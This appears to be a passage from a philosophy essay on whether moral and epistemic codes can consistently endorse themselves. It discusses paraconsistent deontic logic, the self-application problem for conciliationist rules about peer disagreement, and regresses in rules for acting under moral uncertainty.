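Vaz and Maruchi (2025), in *Modeling deontic inconsistencies in moral dilemmas*, argue that logicians have applied paraconsistent deontic logics to the wrong puzzle. Coniglio and Peron applied them to Roderick Chisholm's puzzle, in which a man ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them. He does not go. Standard deontic logic, on the usual formalisation, implies both that he ought to tell them and that he ought not to. A paraconsistent logic stops arbitrary conclusions from following from this conflict, but it does not explain what went wrong, because the puzzle is about how duties combine with "if".

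They recommend DPI instead for moral dilemmas, such as that of a prisoner whose guards let her save only one of her two children. They take the mark on a claim to mean that the situation is not a dilemma. Without the mark, the mother's conflict does not spread to other claims. Someone who denies that real dilemmas exist can mark every claim. *Normative inconsistency and logical theories* (2013) disputes the need for such alternatives, arguing that standard deontic logic can account for conflicting norms.

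### Why containing contradictions is not enough

Neither of these puzzles involves a code that judges itself. For D, a paraconsistent logic seems to help at first. Dropping the principle that requirements never conflict made everything obligatory only because, in classical logic, every claim follows from one that the theory has refuted. Without that step, the conflict over whether D ought to be obligatory remains, but it doesn't make everything obligatory.

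A self-endorsing code still faces a version of Curry's paradox, the argument that appears to prove that Santa Claus exists. Let B be any claim, such as "people torture one another". The diagonal lemma gives a sentence C equivalent to O(C) → B, or "if C ought to be the case, then B".

1. O(O(C) → C). This is self-endorsement.
2. "O(C) → C" implies "O(C) → (O(C) → B)", because C is equivalent to "O(C) → B". This in turn implies "O(C) → B", which is C.
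3. O(C), from steps 1 and 2 by closure.
4. O(O(C)), because step 3 is a theorem.
5. O(B), from steps 3 and 4 by closure, because C is equivalent to "O(C) → B".

So it ought to be that people torture one another. The proof does not use "not" or the principle that requirements never conflict, so tolerating contradictions or conflicts does not block it. A dialetheist cannot accept its conclusion either, since B could be anything.

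The natural step to reject is the second half of step 2, which logicians call contraction: the move from "if A, then if A then B" to "if A, then B". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, dialetheists usually reject contraction because of the ordinary Curry paradox, and stronger versions of that paradox seem to require further changes. This is awkward for the principle that paradoxes of the same kind should have the same solution, because dialetheists accept the liar as a true contradiction but weaken "if" to deal with Curry's sentence.

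The contradictions may also be unnecessary. If we read "not A" as "if A, then something absurd follows", D is the version of C in which B is an absurdity. Rejecting contraction then blocks the proof about D as well, so the code has no contradiction to tolerate.

### Following a contradictory code

A contradiction in a moral code can be easier to live with than a conflict between its requirements. Suppose a code implies both that Ana ought to pay Ben and that it is not the case that she ought to. If she pays, she meets the requirement and breaks no rule, because not being required to pay is different from being forbidden to. Sartre's student has no such option, because his code, though free of contradiction, requires two things he cannot do together.

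The contradiction creates a problem for whoever has to judge Ana. If she does not pay, she has done wrong and has not done wrong, so a judge who must punish all wrongdoers and nobody else ought to punish her and ought not to. Jan's case creates the same problem for a polling clerk who must admit everyone with the right to vote and turn away everyone without it. A private person can often avoid trouble by following the stricter of two contradictory verdicts, but an institution that attaches consequences to verdicts cannot.

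Critics also object that a dialetheist cannot rule anything out, because in a dialetheist's code "Torture is not permissible" leaves open that torture is permissible too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, dialetheists answer that rejecting a claim is different from accepting its denial. To reject a claim is to refuse to believe it, and they reject "Torture is permissible."

A code that relies on this answer has to tell people what to reject. An obvious rule is "Accept every correct claim and reject every other claim." Now consider the claim "You ought to reject this claim." If it is not correct, the rule requires you to reject it, which makes it correct. So it is correct, and you ought both to accept it and to reject it. A paraconsistent logic can contain this conflict, but nobody can do both, so nobody can fully obey the rule. The rule has to make an exception for claims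 about rejection.

A last worry is that people who are allowed to accept contradictions never have to change their minds. Someone shown proof that he owes Ben money could reply that he both owes it and does not owe it. Dialetheists answer that each contradiction needs its own support, and that consistency is one virtue of a theory among others, such as simplicity and explanatory power. This answer seems adequate, because the debtor still has to produce an argument that he does not owe the money, just as he would if contradictions were impossible.

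## The view that a basic code must vouch for itself

A code can be free of contradiction and still give its followers reason to doubt it. The villager who had to believe whatever the elders believed had such a code, because the elders thought adults should work out moral questions for themselves. Philosophers have studied self-undermining rules most closely in the theory of belief, especially rules about how to respond to disagreement. Some conclude that a basic rule has to endorse itself, however much it lets people doubt everything else.

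The discussion concerns peers, people who share all their evidence on a question and are equally good at judging it. Feldman and Warfield (2010), in *Disagreement*, acknowledge that real people rarely match so exactly, but the simplification isolates the effect of the disagreement itself. In a standard example, which Fleisher retells in *How to Endorse Conciliationism*, two friends split a restaurant bill. One works out that each owes $43, and the other, who is just as good at arithmetic, gets $45. Many philosophers think that each should become less confident. Under the more general equal-weight rule, whenever peers disagree, each should move to the average of their two levels of confidence.

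Now suppose the disagreement is about the equal-weight rule itself. You have confidence 0.9 that the rule is correct, and a peer who has read the same arguments has confidence 0.1. The rule requires you to move to 0.5, so following it makes you unsure whether it is correct. Supporters of the rule face this situation in real life, because many able philosophers reject it.

### When the advice becomes incoherent

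So far nothing is incoherent, because the rule requires you to have a confidence of 0.5 in it, and you can. The rule may also still be correct, since your evidence, which now includes your peer's opinion, may be misleading, as a juror's can be. Fleisher contrasts this with the liar sentence, which is paradoxical whatever anyone thinks of it. The equal-weight rule undermines itself only while peers reject it. In 2009 the philosopher David Christensen suggested that its supporters could keep defending it until opinion shifted in its favor. In *Epistemic Modesty Defended* (2013), he concluded that he had underestimated the difficulty.

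The difficulty appears when you and your peer also disagree about something else. Suppose you have confidence 0.8 that promises made under threat are not binding, and your peer has 0.2. The equal-weight rule requires you to move to 0.5. Suppose also that the only serious alternative is the steadfast rule, under which you would stay at 0.8. Applying the equal-weight rule to your disagreement about the rule itself has left you thinking that the two rules are equally likely to be correct, so it seems reasonable to settle halfway between 0.5 and 0.8, at 0.65. This gives you a reason to break the equal-weight rule, which still requires 0.5.

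The figure of 0.65 depends on both the equal-weight rule and a principle of the kind Christensen calls level-connecting, on which doubts about a rule should weaken its influence on your other beliefs. Without such a principle, you can have confidence 0.5 in the rule, keep following it, and have confidence 0.5 about promises. That is consistent but uncomfortable, because your only reason for becoming less sure about promises was a rule you now half doubt.

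The advice is therefore incoherent only if four conditions hold together:

- The rule applies to itself.
- In some situation, following the rule lowers your confidence in it.
- You then have some confidence in a rival rule that gives a different answer to some question.
- Doubts about a rule should weaken its influence on your other beliefs.

A crude level-connecting principle can leave you with no stable confidence in either rule. Fleisher examines the principle that people should follow whichever rule they trust most. Suppose your peer's confidence in the equal-weight rule is 0 instead of 0.1. Averaging that with your 0.9 gives 0.45, which leaves 0.55 for the steadfast rule. You now trust the steadfast rule more, so you follow it and return to 0.9. At 0.9 you trust the equal-weight rule more, so you go back to 0.45. At exactly 0.5 the rules tie, but neither recommends 0.5. Your confidence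 therefore alternates forever, as the claim "C5 is not correct" did under revision theory.

Averaging the two rules' recommendations works better. Take the peer with confidence 0.1 again. At 0.5 you trust the rules equally, and they recommend 0.5 and 0.9, so you move to 0.7. But now you trust the equal-weight rule more, and the weighted average becomes 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.62. The next steps are 0.652 and 0.639. The philosopher Brian Weatherson worried that such adjustments would never settle, and Matt Weiner showed in 2007 that they can. The resting point c satisfies

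c = c × 0.5 + (1 − c) × 0.9,

which gives c = 9/14, or about 0.64. More generally, if you start at x and your peer at y, the resting point is 2x/(x − y + 2). It is stable, but it is higher than the 0.5 that the equal-weight rule requires. Someone who settles there is following the averaging principle instead.

Christensen finds this way of averaging odd, because the more you trust either the equal-weight rule or the steadfast rule, the more averaging lowers your confidence in it. Weintraub (2023), in *Who's Afraid of Disagreement about Disagreement?*, thinks the oddity is harmless, because it comes from what the equal-weight rule is about and arises only when a peer disagrees. Weatherson and Jason Decker argued that you cannot stop after averaging with your peer once, and that repeated averaging would take you from 0.5 to 0.3, 0.2, 0.15 and ever closer to your peer's 0.1. Weintraub replies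 that, just as you get no more news from reading the same newspaper twice, you have no reason to average again because you have already counted your peer's opinion.

### Lewis's consumer magazines

The idea that a trustworthy rule must recommend itself goes back to the philosopher David Lewis's 1971 paper *Immodest Inductive Methods*. Inductive methods are systematic ways of letting evidence determine how confident to be. One can use such a method to estimate how accurate various methods are, including the method itself, and the ranking will depend on which method one uses. Lewis compared this to a market in which every consumer magazine ranks consumer magazines along with other products, so readers would need to know which magazine to trust before they could use the rankings to choose one.

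Lewis called a method immodest if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate. Immodesty is not enough to earn trust. In an example he borrowed, a fortune-teller checks whether crystal-gazing is reliable by looking into her crystal ball, and sees the answer "Yes". But Lewis concluded that immodesty is "a necessary condition for stable trust", because anyone who trusted a method that was not immodest would accept its estimate that a rival is more accurate and switch to the rival. Likewise, if Cephalus's list had included the claim that another list was more reliable, readers would have had a reason to stop relying on it.

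Lewis then asked how many methods in a family described by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap pass this test. Suppose you draw balls from an urn, and each is either red or blue. A method in Carnap's family adds a fixed number λ of imaginary draws, half red and half blue, to the real ones, and takes the share of red in the total as the probability that the next ball will be red. If you have drawn one ball and it was red, the method with λ = 2 gives (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 2/3. The method with λ = 0 gives 1, so a single red ball makes you certain that the next will be red.

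Using one of Carnap's measures of accuracy, Lewis calculated that exactly one method in the family is immodest on any given sample. When all the draws so far have the same colour, that method is the one with λ = 0. He thought using it would be unreasonable, but he still required a method to be immodest and blamed the measure of accuracy instead. A critic soon replied that Lewis had set up his equations wrongly and that every acceptable method in the family is immodest. On either calculation, self-recommendation does not single out a reasonable method.

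### Elga's exemption

Lewis tested methods against the evidence a person actually has. Elga (2010), in *How to Disagree about How to Disagree*, set the stricter requirement that a method never recommend a rival, whatever the evidence. In a passage that Christensen quotes, Elga imagines two methods, M and N, that require incompatible beliefs of anyone who sees lightning and then a rainbow. M also requires people to switch to N as soon as they see lightning. Anyone who sees that sequence therefore gets two incompatible instructions from M, one directly and one through N.

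A peer's disagreement about the equal-weight rule plays the same role as the lightning. Even if everyone accepted the rule, it would still give incompatible advice for a possible situation in which peers reject it. Decker objects that a rule can be good even if it would break down in some imaginable situation. A father's instruction "Always do what your mother says" works well unless she says "Don't do what your father says." Then, if neither parent says anything else, the child obeys her father if and only if she doesn't. Weintraub answers that a household instruction is meant for ordinary circumstances, while a principle of rational belief is supposed to hold in every situation. Her answer seems right for any code that claims to be true everywhere, but households and towns can manage with rules that work in ordinary circumstances.

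Elga concluded that people should move toward their peers' views on everything except disagreement itself. In the example, you would still move to 0.5 about promises, but your peer's doubts about the rule would not move you. Elga even suggests being completely certain that the rule is correct. Following the rule would then never lower your confidence in it, so the conflict could not arise. Löb's limit on what a code can prove about its own proofs does not directly rule this out, because Elga asks for unshakeable confidence in the rule, not a proof of it.

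The exemption looks like special pleading. Elga imagines a reader who complains that *Consumer Reports* rates toasters and cars rigorously, yet has rated itself the best consumer magazine for twenty-eight years in a row. The editors can reply that they offer their ratings as good ones, and that they could not consistently do so while claiming that contrary ratings were better.

This reply shows why the editors cannot rate a rival above themselves, but it does not show that they must rate themselves, since they could choose not to rate magazines. Elga's argument excludes this option only for what he calls a fundamental method, one that no other method governs or evaluates. A method that covers every question has to cover how far to trust it, whereas a rule for settling restaurant bills can leave that to some other standard.

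### Objections to the exemption

Weintraub objects that a magazine cannot simply declare itself the best. In Lewis's argument, its editors have to reach that rating by the procedure they use for everything else. If we apply the equal-weight rule to itself, starting with 0.9 confidence in the rule while one peer has 0.1, our confidence should fall to 0.5. The rule therefore fails its own test, and exempting it from that test hides the failure without fixing it.

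Christensen points out that people reach their views about disagreement by the same sort of complicated philosophical reasoning they use on other controversial topics. Someone only moderately reliable at such reasoning needs a reason to be certain of her view about disagreement. She might think that she reasons unusually well on this topic, or that she got lucky this time, but she has no better reason than her peer to think either.

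Blessenohl (2015), in *Self-Exempting Conciliationism is Arbitrary*, argues that the self-exempting rule has no consistent justification. The usual argument for moving toward a peer's view is that their disagreement is evidence that you have made a mistake. This applies to disagreement about how to respond to disagreement as much as to disagreement about restaurant bills. Someone who uses this argument for restaurant bills and Elga's argument for the rule itself relies on two arguments with contradictory conclusions.

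John Pittard tried to supply the missing justification. He took the equal-weight rule to express deference to one's peers, and he distinguished deferring to a peer's conclusion from deferring to a peer's reasoning. If you lower your confidence in the rule, you move towards your peer's conclusion, but you do so by relying on the rule, which your peer rejects. Staying at 0.9 avoids using reasoning your peer rejects but ignores their conclusion. Neither response is more deferential, so deference gives you no reason to lower your confidence.

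Blessenohl answers that the argument from evidence does not support treating the two kinds of deference as equally important. He adds that Pittard's defence works at best against a peer who rejects the rule outright, and a peer with confidence 0.1 in the rule does not quite do that. Weintraub objects that the two kinds of deference also have unequal effects, because keeping your confidence in the rule commits you to a lifelong policy, whereas you defer to your peer's reasoning only once.

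### Following a rule while doubting it

People can follow a rule without believing that it is correct. The jurist John Austin remarked in 1832 that no sound utilitarian had ever thought a lover should kiss his mistress with the common good in mind. Lovers can serve the common good without any opinion about utilitarianism. Similarly, you can average your opinions with your peers' while suspending judgement about the equal-weight rule. You can obey both "Have confidence 0.5 in the rule" and "Follow the rule", whereas a shopper who needs one toaster cannot obey both "Buy only toaster X" and "Buy only toaster Y".

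A defender of Elga's argument can reply that doubts about a rule should weaken its influence. The plausibility of this principle depends on the scope of "ought", as with the truth norm for belief. If the principle means that anyone who doubts a rule ought to follow it less, then even a foolish doubt weakens a rule. A man who irrationally suspected that he was allowed to believe contradictions would then have some licence to believe them. The principle is more plausible if it means that you ought not to combine doubting a rule with following it fully. You can then comply either by following the rule less or by regaining your confidence in it.

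On this reading, three requirements clash:

- Follow the equal-weight rule fully.
- Doubt the equal-weight rule.
- Do not both doubt a rule and follow it fully.

You can meet any two of these but not all three. The conflict alone does not show which one is mistaken, so it need not be the equal-weight rule.

Fleisher rejects the last requirement. Researchers often champion theories that they do not think likely to be true, which helps research by spreading people over many approaches and keeping them from dropping a theory too early. Fleisher calls this attitude endorsement and distinguishes it from belief. A philosopher whose confidence in the equal-weight rule has dropped below 0.5 can therefore still endorse it and follow it in her research.

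This seems a good account of how philosophers behave, but it does not help a moral code much. Fleisher holds that nobody should base practical action or public policy on a theory she merely endorses. A surgeon who consults her hospital's code needs to know whether to operate, and she should not operate on someone to explore an interesting theory.

### Accepting that ideals can clash

Christensen keeps all three requirements but treats them as products of ideals that sometimes conflict. He thinks Elga's argument proves too much. Suppose you think about a complex question for ten minutes and reach a conclusion, then learn that many people, most of them cleverer than you, have thought long and hard about it and independently and unanimously reached the opposite conclusion. Surely you should become less confident. But a principle that requires this can also require people to doubt the principle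 itself, so Elga's argument would refute it too. The argument would also refute any general principle that required a doctor to doubt her diagnosis after learning that she was badly short of sleep and had taken a drug that distorts judgement.

Christensen therefore looks for a way to keep such modest principles. He traces them to the ideals of respecting evidence of your own mistakes and keeping your confidence in line with what you think the evidence supports. Together these ideals explain why the doctor should doubt her diagnosis, because she has evidence that she misjudged the symptoms and her confidence should reflect it. But when the evidence of a mistake concerns the equal-weight rule itself, no response fully satisfies both ideals. The situation resembles that of Sartre's student, whose duties conflict although neither is mistaken.

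Christensen thinks some response can still be the best one available. He imagines a rule that gives the best response to every possible situation. Anyone who wrote it down would probably face disagreement from experts and should not be certain that she had got it right. The rule would then require her to doubt it, and following it anyway might be the best she could do. On this view, a basic rule need not vouch for itself, but its followers will sometimes fall short of an ideal whatever they do.

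The view has drawbacks, which Christensen accepts. If an expert logician wrongly tells someone that a logical truth is not one, her most rational response may be to become less than certain of it, which breaks the laws of probability. There may also be no tidy formula for weighing the ideals against each other. Weintraub cites Decker's objection that opponents can use the same defence. A steadfast thinker can also say that she violates one ideal to honour another, that of following the original evidence. The defence therefore cannot show that the equal-weight rule is better than its rivals, but Christensen needs it only to show that Elga has not refuted modest principles.

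In 2021 Christensen went further and argued that it can be perfectly rational to have a confidence that you think is irrational. Suppose a much better philosopher than you thinks that deferring to others is irrational because it compromises intellectual autonomy. You may take her view seriously and suspect that your deference is irrational, while still expecting it to make your beliefs more accurate. Weintraub replies that this does not cover two people who care only about accuracy but disagree about how far to move towards a peer's opinion, for example halfway or a fifth of the way. Neither has any other value that could explain the gap between accuracy and rationality.

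### Settling the rule first

Weintraub gives up the requirement to follow the equal-weight rule fully. Someone who doubts a rule for handling disagreements should decide how far to trust it before using it, just as a driver who suspects that her brakes are faulty checks them before setting off. In the example, you would first move to 0.64 on the rule. When you turned to promises, you would then weight the two rules by 0.64 and 0.36, which gives 0.64 × 0.5 + 0.36 × 0.8, or about 0.61. Weintraub argues that once you have adopted the new mixture, the old requirement to move to 0.5 no longer applies, so there is no conflict.

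The result is also less sceptical than many people feared. A confidence of 0.64 may be enough to count as believing the rule. Doubting the equal-weight rule also raises your confidence in the steadfast rule, so you concede less in disagreements on every other subject.

Weintraub's answer is consistent, but its basic rule is now to weight each rule by your confidence in it. Elga's argument applies to that new rule unless Weintraub exempts it. Someone who doubts the new rule will need a way to handle that doubt at the next level up.

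### Whether mistakes about rationality can be rational

The remaining option is to deny that anyone ought to doubt a correct rule. In *Rationality's Fixed Point* (2015), Titelbaum defends the thesis that "Mistakes about the requirements of rationality are mistakes of rationality." People can usually have false beliefs without being irrational, because evidence can mislead them, but Titelbaum denies that a person's total evidence can mislead her about what rationality requires. He limits the thesis to truths that one can know by reflection alone, so if someone writes a requirement of rationality on a napkin and you misread it, you may be wrong about what it says without being irrational.

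Titelbaum argues from the premise that akrasia, or having an attitude that you think is irrational, is itself irrational. Here is a simple argument of this kind. Suppose your situation rationally requires confidence 0.5 in some claim, but you believe that rationality forbids it. If you have confidence 0.5, you are akratic, and if you don't, you lack the confidence that rationality requires. Either way, your mistake about rationality comes with a failure to be rational. This covers only mistakes about your own present situation, and extending it to other situations needs further argument.

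Titelbaum also compares claims about rationality with logical truths. Suppose a theory lets people doubt that if all humans are mortal, then Socrates, a human, is mortal. It may then have to let them be more confident that all humans are mortal than that Socrates is. So a theory cannot drop the requirement to accept logical truths without also losing requirements of consistency. Titelbaum thinks requirements of rationality are similar, in that something is not a requirement if rationality permits you to disbelieve that it is one. The comparison is suggestive, but a child can reason by a rule long before she has any opinion about it.

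The thesis forbids false beliefs about rationality but does not demand true ones, so it does not stop you from suspending judgement about the equal-weight rule at 0.5. But if your confidence in the rule is 0.9 and nine peers have confidence 0.1, the average is 0.18, and the rule requires you to think that the rule itself is probably incorrect. If Titelbaum is right, no correct rule can require that. He agrees with Elga that the unrestricted equal-weight rule is false, but for a different reason. Elga's argument concerns what a method can consistently recommend, while Titelbaum's thesis concerns whether the person's belief is true. On Titelbaum's view, someone who becomes certain of a false rule of rationality has made a rational mistake, even if she is consistent.

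Titelbaum infers that, when peers disagree, whichever of them judged the evidence correctly should stand firm. He stresses that he is evaluating states of mind, not telling people what to do. As advice, the conclusion seems useless, since each peer thinks that he or she judged the evidence correctly. Christensen's doctor is a harder problem for him. If her diagnosis happens to be what the evidence supports, Titelbaum's view seems to imply that she should keep full confidence in it, despite learning about the drug and the lack of sleep.

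### From rules of belief to moral codes

Lewis and Elga's arguments are about methods for forming beliefs from evidence. Applying their conclusions to a moral code is a further step, which works best for a code that claims to be true at all times and includes a standard for settling moral questions, such as "On moral questions, give your peers' opinions equal weight."

Philosophers disagree about whether such a standard would be right. Feldman and Warfield list as an open question whether people should treat moral disagreements as they treat empirical ones. They summarise Ralph Wedgwood's view that it is rational to have a fundamental trust in your own moral intuitions that you cannot have in anyone else's. If he is right, both peers in a moral dispute may keep their views, and the disagreement need not make either of them doubt her code. But his view seems better at explaining why people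 rely on their own intuitions than at showing that those intuitions are more likely to be correct than other people's.

Weintraub reports that William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord think people should give significant credence to moral theories other than the one they favour, because ethics is hard and vested interests can bias moral beliefs. A code that required such humility about every moral theory, itself included, would be in the same position as the equal-weight rule. Its author could follow Elga and exempt it, but she would persuade few people by demanding humility about every moral theory except her own.

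Titelbaum's thesis applies to some moral beliefs because it covers mistakes about what practical rationality requires as well as mistakes about rational belief. Anyone who accepts it and agrees with Kant that moral requirements are requirements of practical reason can infer that false beliefs about basic moral requirements are irrational. But someone who thinks that a cruel man can be perfectly rational gets no reason from the thesis to accept this conclusion.

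A code of conduct can produce Elga's conflict without any level-connecting principle. Suppose a religious community's basic rule is that members ought to do whatever the majority thinks they ought to do. The majority thinks that members ought to fast, and also that each member ought to follow her own conscience. Clara's conscience tells her not to fast. The basic rule turns both of the majority's opinions into requirements, so by itself it requires Clara both to fast and not to fast.

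The community can keep its basic rule open to question by treating the decision about conscience as replacing the old rule from a certain date, as the Danes could do with section 88 of their constitution. Clara then ought to follow the majority before that date and her conscience after it. An enacted code can authorise its own successor because nobody supposes that it was always in force. A code presented as true at all times cannot use dates in this way, so Elga's argument mainly threatens such codes.

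Even then, a code can recommend a rival without implying that the rival is more accurate. Lewis's argument depends on a method's estimate that a rival is closer to the truth, which is a reason to believe the rival instead. A self-effacing moral theory may imply only that people would behave better if they believed a different theory, and someone can accept that without thinking the other theory is true.

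## Using a code to settle doubts about that same code

Weintraub advises people to decide how far to trust a rule before they use it, but they need some rule for making that decision. Anyone unsure which moral theory is right has the same difficulty. Suppose Ana has promised to help Ben move house, and a charity then asks her to drive patients to hospital the same afternoon. She is 60 per cent confident in a utilitarian theory on which driving is slightly better, and 40 per cent confident in a theory on which breaking the promise is a serious wrong.

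The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes several rules for people in her position. Under "My Favorite Theory", she acts on the theory she has most confidence in and ignores the other, so she drives. Under another rule, she maximises expected choiceworthiness. She works out how strong the reasons for each act would be on each theory, averages the results weighted by her confidence in each theory, and picks the act with the highest average. Driving risks a serious wrong for a slight gain, so under this rule she probably helps Ben.

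Ana may well be unsure which of these rules is correct. She then needs a rule for acting under that doubt, and she can doubt that rule too. If her code includes her rules for handling doubt, and each doubt about the code has to be settled by one of its rules, then either some rule settles doubts about itself or each rule has another above it without end, as with Tarski's levels.

### Acting before the doubts end

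The philosopher Andrew Sepielli, writing in The Philosophers' Magazine, finds two problems here, one of which is about consistency. Suppose an adviser called Tim gives you a rule for acting under moral doubt. You doubt the rule, so he gives you a second one for choosing between such rules, and its advice differs from the first rule's. If Tim insists on the first rule, he ignores your doubt, which he could have done at the start by insisting on the correct moral theory. If he prefers the second, he has to withdraw his earlier advice.

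Sepielli calls the other the "Guidance Regress Problem". He wants a morality that people can use to guide what they do, and someone with doubts at every level seems to have no guidance. Yet he has never felt paralysed by this, which he explains by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. He is uncertain about the strings on a guitar only in the sense that he would not bet his life on what they are, and he can play a chord without thinking. With a banjo he is consciously uncertain and has to work the chord out. People need rules only for conscious uncertainty, which usually ends after a level or two.

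That explains how people can act, but Sepielli doubts that it makes their actions any less reckless. Suppose a doctor is unsure whether a child can safely take a medicine. She drinks some coffee, suddenly feels confident and writes the prescription. The child is no safer than if the doctor had written it while in doubt.

He concludes that rules for handling doubt postpone recklessness without removing it, and that postponing it is worthwhile. Someone who acts while unsure between moral theories is usually following some rule for doubt without noticing. Once she notices the alternatives, she can combine the rules she finds plausible instead of acting as if there were only one. She will still combine them in a way she hasn't examined, but she will have given some weight to everything she thinks might be right.

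This gives anyone who already thinks plausible rules deserve some weight a good reason to reflect further. But a person who applies the idea behind My Favorite Theory at every level will see nothing wrong with ignoring all the rules except her favourite. Sepielli's argument therefore relies on a norm that this person doubts.

### Levels that converge

The endless levels would do little harm if the rules converged higher up. Philip Trammell proved in 2021 that they must converge under certain conditions.

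Suppose two theories value an act at 10 and 0, and both value the only alternative at 5. At every level above the theories, Ana takes seriously two rules for combining the two values from the level below. The bold rule gives the higher value a weight of 0.7 and the lower value 0.3. The cautious rule gives them weights of 0.4 and 0.6. At level 1 the bold rule values the act at 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and the cautious rule values it at 4. Ana does not know which rule is right, so at level 2 she applies both rules to 7 and 4. The table shows the levels that follow and compares the results with those of a second pair of rules.

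| Level | Bold rule | Cautious rule | "Take the highest" | "Take the lowest" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.1 | 5.2 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 5.83 | 5.56 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 5.75 | 5.67 | 10 | 0 |

The gap between the bold and cautious values shrinks at each level to 0.3 of its previous size, and both values approach 40/7, or about 5.71. If both values were 40/7, each rule would return 40/7 again. Ana can stop at level 2, because from there on both values are above 5. Both rules therefore rank the act above the alternative, and she can choose it without knowing which rule is correct. If the alternative were worth exactly 40/7, the rules would rank the two options differently at every finite level, but the options would be equally good in the limit.

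With "take the highest" and "take the lowest", the values stay at 10 and 0 for ever. The assumption that makes the difference is that rules compromise. Tarsney, in *Metanormative Regress*, lists it among the conditions of Trammell's theorem:

- At each level, Ana gives some credence to only finitely many rules.
- Every rule gives a value to every act.
- All the values are on one scale, so that it makes sense to compare the sizes of differences.
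- Every rule compromises. It values an act strictly between the highest and lowest values one level down, unless those are equal.

These conditions guarantee convergence only if the levels can continue beyond all the finite ones. Suppose the rules close 10 per cent of the remaining gap between the two values at level 1, 1 per cent at level 2, 0.1 per cent at level 3 and so on. If the two values move by equal amounts, they approach about 9.45 and 0.55 and never meet. A level above all the finite ones could start from those values and narrow the gap again. To get convergence within the finite levels, Trammell assumed that the same rules recur at every level, and that small changes in the values one level down cause only small changes in a rule's output.

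A single uncompromising rule can determine the result even when it does not prevent convergence. Suppose Ana is 99 per cent confident that an act is worth 10 and 1 per cent confident that it is worth 0. At every level she is also 99 per cent confident in averaging by confidence and 1 per cent confident in "take the lowest". Averaging then gives the act a value of 9.9 at the first level, 9.80 at the second, 9.70 at the third, and less than 0.07 by level 500. She ends up having to prefer any alternative that is certain to be worth 0.1, although she was almost sure that the act was worth 10 and that averaging was right.

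Tarsney doubts that the theorem solves the problem in general. My Favorite Theory does not compromise, and many moral theories do not measure choiceworthiness on a scale. Kant's, for example, sorts acts into those that satisfy his basic principle and those that violate it. Tarsney adds that an ideal reasoner should probably give some credence to infinitely many rules. These objections seem right, though someone whose doubts meet the theorem's conditions can still rely on it.

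### What convergence takes for granted

Ana can reach a verdict through convergence without being certain of any particular rule, but she has to be certain that the correct rule compromises at enough levels. If rules compromised only at every tenth level, the gap would shrink only at those levels, but it would still close. The claim that correct rules compromise is about how people ought to respond to doubt, so Ana has to be certain of a norm. If she starts to doubt it, "take the highest" and "take the lowest" become serious candidates again, and the values may never converge.

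She also needs a norm that connects the numbers to action, because someone could accept every figure in the table and still ask why they should act on the value the levels converge on. These norms are weaker than any moral theory and easier to believe, but the argument exempts them from doubt, much as Elga held that a basic rule must be dogmatic about itself.

abramdemski (2020), in *Normativity*, a post about how AI systems might learn human values, proposes to keep doubt at every level. On this proposal a system would learn how people reason at all the levels, and no particular way of reasoning would be beyond revision. A reader objected that any formal version would still need fixed assumptions. abramdemski replied that fixed assumptions can be very light, as with the hardware of a programmable computer, which stays the same while it runs very different programs. The proposed system would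 assume more than that, but it could still learn any particular way of choosing between hypotheses. That concedes the reader's point, but it also suggests a sensible aim for a code that revises itself, which is to keep the fixed part small.

### Norms that bind people who doubt them

A different response is that a norm can apply to Ana even if she doubts it. Normative externalism is the view that at least one norm binds people whatever they believe about it.

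Tarsney argues that we must accept this view to avoid a regress. Suppose instead that a norm applies to someone who doubts it only if a higher norm that applies to her permits the act in light of her doubts. A reasonable person has some doubt, at every level, about whether any given act is permissible. No norm then applies to her, so no act is ever rationally permissible for her. The argument concerns an ideal reasoner, for whom thinking takes no time or effort, so she cannot justify an act by saying she had to stop deliberating somewhere. It is hard to believe that such a reasoner could never make a rational choice.

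His second argument does not rely on levels. Suppose a norm of rationality applied only to people who were at least 50 per cent confident in its verdict. If Ana were 47 per cent confident that rationality required her to help Ben, she could conclude with certainty that it did not. This is clearly a bad way to settle the question, which suggests that people can be wrong about what rationality requires of them.

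Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden apply externalism to morality. They hold that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and on the person's beliefs or evidence about other matters, but not on the person's moral beliefs. Harman argues that if it did depend on moral beliefs, moral ignorance would be an excuse, and she denies that it is. According to a review of his book *Normative Externalism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Weatherson thinks what matters is which principles the evidence actually supports, whatever a person thinks it supports.

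This prevents the regress, but it has a major drawback. Suppose eating factory-farmed meat is in fact permissible and slightly better for the person eating it. Then someone ought to eat it even if they have compelling arguments that it is almost certainly a serious wrong.

Tarsney's main objection comes from a case by Abelard Podgorski. You think two moral theories are equally likely, and one of them is correct. You can choose a safe option, worth 0 on both theories, or a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. The outcomes are worth 1 and −2 on the first theory, and −2 and 1 on the second. The gamble's average value is −0.5 on each theory, so this kind of externalism requires you to choose the safe option whichever theory is correct. But suppose you also know that the first outcome will happen if the first theory is correct, and the second outcome if the second theory is. The gamble is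 then certain to be worth 1, but this kind of externalism still requires you to choose the safe option, which you know is worse.

Tarsney therefore relies on a norm one level up, the enkratic principle, which requires people to act in line with their beliefs about their reasons. For cases of doubt he formulates it as maximising expected choiceworthiness, although he thinks a different formula could serve the same purpose. This version recommends Podgorski's gamble. It also takes into account Ana's doubts about morality but not her doubts about the principle itself, so she doesn't need a third level of norms.

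Tarsney argues that counting the first kind of doubt and ignoring the second is not arbitrary, because rationality consists in responding well to your beliefs about your reasons, and a belief about what rationality requires is a different kind of belief. If Ana mistakenly accepts My Favorite Theory, she will think that rationality requires her to drive. But she can still see that the reasons for helping Ben might be much stronger, and she should respond to those.

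This seems a good defence of the principle as a standard for judging Ana, but it does not solve Sepielli's problem, because Ana cannot guide herself by a principle she rejects. Weatherson replies that any theory of how to act has to judge people who sincerely reject it. Bradley (2026), in *Internalism without cartesianism privilege*, defends an "Uber-norm" that always gives guidance, but he is concerned with people who cannot tell exactly what state of mind they are in.

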